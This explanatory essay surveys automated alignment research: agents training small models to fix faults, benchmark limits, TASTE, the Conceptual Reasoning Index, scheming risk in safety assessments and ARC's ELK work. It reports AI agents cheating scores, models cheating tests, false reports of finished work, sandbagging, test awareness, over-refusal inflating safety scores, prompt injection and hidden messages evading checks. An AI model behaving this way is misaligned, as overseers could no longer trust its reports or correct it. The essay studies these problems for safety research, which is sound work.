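The score is the share of the gap between a model's initial performance and a perfect score that a method closes. If a model behaves well in 40 percent of test cases before training and 85 percent afterwards, the method has closed (85 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 75 percent of the gap. The formula has the same form as PGR, which uses another model's performance in place of the perfect score.

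Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 percent on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is about 57 percent, but the geometric mean is 40 percent. If any benchmark shows no improvement, the whole score is zero, so a method can't score well by improving only one or two.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, they wrote a training program that ran for about half an hour on a small model. They could not use benchmark data or copy behaviour from a stronger model, and another copy of Opus 4.8 read their code to enforce this. According to Anthropic, the share of the headroom that the best methods closed ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking.

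Chen and colleagues then ran three further tests:

- **A benchmark the agents had never seen.** The top method beat the original model on all ten faults. However, the team chose benchmarks that probed the same mechanism. A fix for lying under pressure, for example, didn't have to work on a model that someone instructs to lie.
- **Behavioural audits.** In Petri, an open-source tool, one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns. The selected methods did better than the original model in almost every comparison.
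- **Larger models.** The gains held when the team applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but this check could catch only large losses. All ten reported methods lowered scores on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They passed because the samples were too small to confirm a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points.

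For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 methods for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

The researchers could not revise a method after seeing its score, though, which is a severe handicap when a method scores zero for failing to improve even one benchmark. On three of the seven faults, no human method that passed the ability check scored above zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' result is also probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. They don't treat the human and agent results as directly comparable, and suggest that agents find promising methods for people to refine.

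The choice of comparison matters a lot in Anthropic's results for deception. The agents closed an average of 85 percent of the headroom over several runs, while the human methods closed an average of 20 percent. But Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal. Both of those methods also center on training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

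A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and none became a reported result. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may share the agents' blind spots. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning.

### Where the scale ends

Closing a gap on a benchmark is like proving a special case in mathematics, because the method works in some situations and the rest remain open. But a proved special case holds for every object it covers, while a benchmark in this study tests about 200 examples on average. Further training might also undo the improvement, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether it survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

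The larger difference is in what a perfect score would prove. Mathematicians have proved that lowering the upper bound on the de Bruijn–Newman constant to 0 would establish the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has proved that a model with perfect scores on three deception benchmarks is honest, or that a PGR of 1 between two small models means people could supervise a far more capable one. Calculating PGR also requires a ceiling, which researchers can measure only with correct answers they wouldn't have in the situation the experiment simulates. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues more generally that nobody can measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI directly, so researchers have to aim at proxies.

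Chen and colleagues tested how far progress on one benchmark carries over to others for the same fault. They gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0 percent and −11.9 percent, where the negative figure means the model got worse. Three teams working on disguised harmful requests, each with a different benchmark, got similar results. Improvement on several benchmarks is therefore much better evidence of progress than the same improvement on one.

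Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean better behaviour. For two faults, the team ranked the agents' methods by score and audited four of them with Petri, which rates bad behaviour from 1 to 10:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

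Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. This could be because there is little more to learn from the benchmarks, or because such small models can't get much safer with half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues also point out that the returns may be steady on a logarithmic scale, but that four methods per fault are too few to tell. On this evidence, a reviewer shouldn't prefer one method to another only because it closed a few more points of headroom.

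A model can also look safer by refusing to help. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of harmful behaviour. Their best accepted method scored 21.6 on a combined scale of headroom closed. Another method scored 48.0 and was better on nine of the ten behaviours, but it failed the team's checks because the model refused too many harmless requests. Without that check, it would have wrongly won. The team had anticipated this side effect, but checks like these miss any side effect that nobody has thought to measure.

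The study's most ambitious result should be read with the same caution. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the headroom on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. It used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. But Sonnet 5 had chosen its method using this same audit, which covered only ten faults, and production training must also address others, such as political bias.

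### The case for more benchmarks

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that the field needs many more tasks of this kind. AISafetyResearchBench doesn't exist yet. It is a suggested name for a large benchmark covering most kinds of safety research that can be scored, which frmsaul calls "number-go-up tasks". AI companies already use benchmarks to improve their models at capabilities research, and frmsaul wants the same pressure applied to safety research. Companies would compete for the top score, and researchers would learn which tasks they could delegate to which models.

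Such a benchmark might also reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. A low score would be a reason to investigate but not proof, since the model might be bad at the work.

Smaller benchmarks already exist for particular kinds of safety research. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can work out what is represented inside a language model. Across 20 tasks, agents came close to an expert reference at telling concepts apart in the model's internal activity, but were much worse at using what they found to steer the model. A general benchmark would need to report such results separately, because an average would hide differences that researchers need to know about when deciding what to delegate.

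frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising and why. Other evidence suggests this work will be hard to hand over. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people still play a pivotal role when agents help to create benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also reports that current agents are not good enough at locating the places where research has gamed its score. Chen and colleagues checked roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark, and a very large collection would need a great deal of such checking.

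More benchmarks would still be useful. Wen and colleagues also recommend letting agents work on several tasks at once, then testing their methods on entirely new data. The prompt-injection experiment supports this and suggests that a variety of benchmarks matters more than a single popular leaderboard. Organisers would have to keep some tests private and replace them occasionally, because companies competing for the top score would soon fit their models to the public ones.

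Some questions would not fit in any such collection. frmsaul gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this by using models up to 4.7 times larger, but this was possible only because those models already existed.

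## Alignment research that has no agreed score

Someone has to decide what even a full set of benchmark results implies about a more capable system that nobody has used yet. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, argue that this decision could go disastrously wrong even if no AI agent tries to sabotage the research.

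They imagine a chain of AI systems. Copies of the current system work with human researchers to align the next one. The findings go into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys that system, and it helps to assess its own successor. The argument has four premises:

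1. A safety assessment depends on tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.
2. Agents that learn from human judgements of such tasks will make mistakes, mostly of the kind that reviewers are least likely to notice.
3. The studies behind an assessment share assumptions, so anyone who treats them as independent will be too confident.
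4. Researchers can't safely learn from a wrong assessment, because they might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

If all four hold, a safety assessment could survive extensive human checks and still be badly wrong.

### How much of the work is fuzzy

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, such as the experiments that tried to raise PGR, they check whether a number improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. Carlsmith includes mathematics in normal science because people have strong methods for checking it even without a proof assistant. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can evaluate the work only by thinking and arguing about it. Relativity doesn't count as conceptual research by this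 definition, although its concepts were new, because physicists could test its predictions.

Carlsmith considers much alignment research normal science and expects people to evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. He is more pessimistic about evaluating conceptual work, such as identifying new threats or arguing that a system is safe to deploy.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, draws the lines slightly differently. A reviewer can check different things for each type:

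| Type of work | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | Finding which training methods raise a benchmark score | Whether the experiment was sound and the result repeats |
| Conceptual research | Deciding what the benchmark should measure | Whether the argument holds up |
| Direct alignment work | Auditing the training data of one particular model | How that model behaves, as far as tests can show |

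Cotton-Barratt groups benchmark design with conceptual research because progress on it is equally hard to verify, though benchmark design usually counts as empirical work. He expects automated empirical research to arrive anyway, since it needs nearly the same skills as making AI more capable. That makes it more urgent to work out which benchmark scores are worth improving.

The first premise needs only the final assessment to be fuzzy, whether or not most alignment research is. Carlsmith accepts that this assessment is at least partly conceptual. The disagreement is over how much new conceptual work that assessment needs. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances, and that this system could then help with the rest.

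Bowkis and colleagues would reply that work that looks routine also involves fuzzy judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what happens.

### How often researchers agree

If human judgement of research were reliable, experienced researchers should at least agree with each other. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often they do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for empirical safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, the team checked whether one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of the pair in the other discussion.

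Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53 percent of the time, barely more often than chance. After discussion, they agreed 68 percent of the time when the first researcher was strongly confident in their preference, but no more often than chance when the first researcher was less confident.

Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the clearest cases, keeping only pairs where the preference was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least 2 points. They estimate human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs at 77 percent. For many pairs, nobody outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where someone outside the discussion had scored both, agreement was 83 percent.

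Of the AI models, Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference most often, at 60 percent of the time, plus or minus about 10 points. No other model clearly beat chance.

Part of the gap seems to come from the models using the wrong criterion. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall average was 60 percent, so it must have matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which the proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. The team told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but they did so anyway. When the team hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

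The comparison was also uneven. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter pointed out that the researchers had talked to each other and revised their scores, while the models judged alone. One of the developers conceded that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers do after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which isn't long enough for a considered opinion.

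The recorded discussions help explain why people disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, one person had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23 percent, they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and only an experiment could settle that. In another 21 percent, they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which neither a conversation nor an experiment would settle.

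These results support the claim that judging research proposals is fuzzy, but they don't show that human judgement is systematically flawed, because researchers who shared a flaw would tend to agree.

### What agreement with experts can show

A simple model makes this limit precise. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

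chance of agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

If researchers agree with each other 77 percent of the time, each could be right about 87 percent of the time (q ≈ 0.87) or about 13 percent of the time (q ≈ 0.13), because both values of q give the same agreement rate.

With the more flattering solution, the researchers would be right on 87 percent of pairs, so a perfect judge would match them on only those pairs and lose points on the rest. Fable 5's 60 percent agreement with the researchers would then correspond to picking the better proposal about 64 percent of the time.

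Safety researchers are presumably not wrong 87 percent of the time, but a whole field can overrate a technique for years, and a model that recognised the mistake would score lower on TASTE. A high score would show that a model can predict experienced researchers' judgments, which could save them a lot of time. To find out whether those judgments are right, someone would have to carry out a sample of the proposals, including some the researchers rejected.

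Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, rely less on expert opinion. Their index, from Redwood Research and Anthropic, combines three tests:

| Test | Weight | What the model does | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk | Matching expert ratings |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Gives probabilities and preferences on conceptual questions | Being consistent |
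| DTBench | 20% | Answers questions about decisions that involve copies or predictions of itself | Being correct |

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100. The practical maximum is about 91. The expert ratings are noisy enough that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, which makes up 60% of the total. With a perfect score on the other 40%, the total would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91.

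LMCA uses ratings of arguments instead of conclusions. This is a good choice, because people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree that an objection to it is strong. Reviewers of partial progress also have to make similar judgments. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a model can do well partly by predicting one person's opinions. Other researchers rated some of the same arguments, and they agreed with each other more than the models agreed with them. Epoch AI reports LMCA scores as correlations, which don't change if a model rates every argument too high by the same amount.

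ACCoRD tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent, which requires no expert opinion. For example, a model has made a mistake if it gives a claim a 30 percent chance of being true but gives a 40 percent chance that this claim and a second one are both true. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a model's probabilities can be consistent and all wrong.

Opus 5 had the top score on this index but was near chance on TASTE. TASTE has so few pairs that the low score could be bad luck, but rating arguments and choosing research projects may also be quite different skills.

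### Mistakes that reviewers miss

The second premise is a version of selection against a flawed grader. Training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the others. AI systems may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

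Training can increase the share of mistakes that go unnoticed without increasing their number. Suppose agents make 100 mistakes and reviewers catch 80. After training, the agents make 25 mistakes and reviewers catch 5. The share that reviewers catch has fallen from 80 to 20 percent, but 20 mistakes get through in both cases, so the published work is no worse. The danger is that reviewers now find few mistakes and conclude that few exist. More mistakes will get through if the agents also learn to write more persuasively, or if they produce far more work, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about both.

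The evidence on current systems is less direct than the argument needs. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29 percent of samples. These figures include only cases that someone caught, so they don't measure how many mistakes go unnoticed.

A better way to find out is to plant mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in research papers while another team, with help from AI, tries to find them. They also suggest giving non-experts tasks that only experts can mark. The non-experts stand in for people supervising work beyond their ability, and the experts check whether they succeeded. Carlsmith proposes a similar test for philosophy, using subtly bad arguments whose flaws readers initially miss. These experiments would test the premise directly,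 although a planted error may be easier to find than one that no person would have thought of.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues also describe ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate how much this matters, suppose the chance of scheming is 20 percent before anyone reads the papers, and a favourable paper is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming as if it is.

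1. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds of scheming, so ten divide the odds by 1,024. They fall from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 4,100, a chance of 0.02 percent.
2. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would have produced equally favourable papers. The ten papers then multiply the odds by 0.9/1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101, and the chance of scheming is about 2.5 percent, a hundred times higher.
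3. More papers of the same kind barely help. However many there are, the chance stays above 2.4 percent, because none of them tests the theory.

One good study of the theory itself would be worth far more. If it reduced the chance that the theory is wrong from 10 percent to 1 percent, the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.3 percent. A reviewer should therefore give a lot of credit to work that tests a common assumption, even if it produces no new safety technique.

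This works only for assumptions that someone has noticed. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI model also share their training and much of their way of thinking. Using models from several companies would probably help, though many were trained on similar data.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then scoring these by how well a different agent can predict the original conclusions from them. This resembles consequence-based utility, and it would leave people with much less to read. However, research built on a single mistaken theory might be especially easy to condense, so a high score wouldn't show that the conclusions were true.

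### Learning from failure

OpenAI had to withdraw some of its October mathematics manuscripts, but there were few other consequences. A mistake in the safety assessment of a very capable system could lead to irreversible harm before anyone discovered it.

So far, though, developers have been able to learn from failures. *Alignment is not solved*, by Jan Leike of Anthropic, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 showed signs of recognising when it was being tested. His team found and removed a dataset that caused much of this. The final model recognised tests less often and behaved better. Leike says this is still alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. He admits that a good part of a year's research on hard fuzzy tasks made little progress. But he thinks developers need only build a system as good as people at alignment research, and people could still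 follow that system's work.

A reader's comment on the essay objects that such work involves small judgements throughout. An agent writing a new program decides how to organise it, what to plot and which patterns look interesting, and nobody can double-check every choice.

The fourth premise therefore seems weak for today's systems and much stronger for a system that people can no longer follow and that could do great damage. Researchers learn useful things from the earlier systems, but a method can work on each of them and then fail on the dangerous one.

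Carlsmith proposes judging the process that produced a piece of work as well as the work itself. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and who reviewed it. Knowing the process also affects how much weight the output deserves as evidence. For example, a detailed, consistent alibi is good evidence only if the suspect couldn't have made it up.

Evidence about an AI system's process could come from tools that reveal what the system is trying to do, or from studies of how its behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence that it will also do well on level 3.

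Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can directly measure whether good behaviour carries over to tasks that nobody can mark. They are right, and a scheming model could also deliberately behave well on level 2. Both problems make process evidence uncertain, but all other evidence about such tasks is uncertain too. The level 2 result should still raise a reviewer's confidence somewhat, and more if several different kinds of task show the same pattern.

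Cotton-Barratt gives another reason to look at the process. People may be better at working out which training methods produce aligned systems than at measuring how aligned the systems are. If so, a developer who picks whatever scores best on the available tests could end up with a worse system than one who follows the most sensible method.

### A prize for defeating known counterexamples

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ran a contest that paid for partial answers to a conceptual alignment problem. The problem, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to get an AI system to report what it knows.

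Suppose a model predicts what a security camera will show. A thief steals a diamond and feeds the camera a fake picture of it. The model may correctly predict that the picture will show the diamond, even though its internal state contains the information that the diamond is gone. Developers then train a "reporter" to answer questions using that internal state. The reporter could be honest and translate the information in the state, or dishonest and give the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Both kinds give the same answers in every case that people can check, so ordinary training can't distinguish between them.

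The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far. A strategy could win even if ARC then found a new counterexample showing that it didn't solve ELK.

According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, people sent in 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Three of the ideas show how the rule worked:

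| Idea | Counterexample | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the model's internal state | The reporter picks at random among stories that fit the video. ARC had already listed this | Honourable mention |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the model's internal state changes a little | The model might store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning | Prize |
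| Reward answers that help another AI system, with safeguards against simple hidden messages | The reporter hides messages in answers that people can't check, such as what is on the dark side of the moon | Prize |

ARC's contest used a clever way to score progress without a known solution. A prize meant that none of the old counterexamples defeated the proposal, which is much more definite than a score of 4 out of 7. But the judges still had to decide what counted as a new counterexample. For one group of proposals, ARC found a counterexample that was technically different from an old one but had the same structure, and it wasn't sure whether the proposals deserved a prize. ARC admitted to making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to applying slightly inconsistent standards during the contest.

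Defeating the known counterexamples also doesn't show that a solution is near. ARC found counterexamples to each of the main families of proposals, and most submissions explored approaches it had already considered. But a counterexample only has to be possible, and ARC acknowledged that such situations might never come up in practice. A strategy that failed only in very strange cases could still be the best one available.

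The rule would be hard to apply today, because an AI system could read the list of counterexamples and write thousands of strategies designed to avoid them. ARC would then have to find a new flaw in each one. It would be better to require each proposal to include a record of a serious search for counterexamples, and to pay separately for any new ones, because a good counterexample is usually much easier to check than a claim that none exists. ARC offered prizes for proposals that came with novel counterexamples.

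### Whether a theorem bears on real systems

The contest didn't solve ELK, and ARC has since moved on to a more specific goal. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) says that its writer, a visitor, had found it hard to see what experiments ELK suggested for existing models. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the new aim as understanding a neural network's outputs better than random sampling can, where sampling means running the network on many random inputs and looking at the results.

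Sampling is bad at finding rare failures. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees one particular six-digit code, which appears in one random test in a million. Then 100,000 random tests would miss it about 90 percent of the time. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* compares analyzing the network to learning one digit of a combination lock. If the analysis shows that the code starts with 8, testers can sample only from those codes, and 100,000 random tests will find the right one about 63 percent of the time. A full explanation of the mechanism would reveal the code without any tests.

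The central conjecture of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the matching sampling principle, is roughly that for any setting of a network's parameters, there is an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does with similar computing power. Special cases make good mathematical problems. ARC has methods that compete with sampling on several of them, and it has opened a contest to improve its estimates for random networks, whose parameters are randomly generated rather than trained.

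AI systems already contribute to this research. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who has come back to run ARC, writes that its researchers use "extensive AI assistance" and that it wants to automate its work as quickly as possible. He doesn't attribute any particular theorem to AI, so there is nothing yet to compare with the record on the Erdős problems.

A reviewer of such a theorem has to judge separately whether it is proved and whether it bears on real systems. Lean can settle the first question once someone has checked the formal statement. To see why the second needs its own judgement, suppose a model misbehaves when two of its internal units are active together, and each is active on 1 input in 1,000. In a random network, the two might be nearly independent, so both would be active on about 1 input in a million. Training could link them so that they always switch on together,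 and the model would then misbehave on 1 input in 1,000. A correct theorem about random networks could therefore give a rate of misbehaviour about 1,000 times too low for the trained model.

Trained networks also contain facts about the world. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives the example of a model that has learned that "Obama" often follows "Barack". An explanation of why the model predicts text well has to take this fact as given, because it can't be derived from the mathematics of the network. Random networks contain no such facts, so success with them doesn't show that ARC's methods can handle what trained networks learn about the world.

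Christiano acknowledges a gap between the mathematics and the goal. He thinks all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them will be practical for neural networks. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. A critic similarly praises parts of the mathematics in *ARC's research agenda* but finds its value for safety unclear.

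The same two judgements apply to theorems about debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time can settle much harder questions this way than by checking answers directly. Their proof assumes that the judge decides the final small question correctly. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, point out that in a safety assessment experts may disagree about the small questions too, and that the answers are correlated probabilities rather than steps in a deduction. If an AI system proved a stronger debate theorem, a reviewer could accept the proof at once and should then examine its assumptions about the judge.
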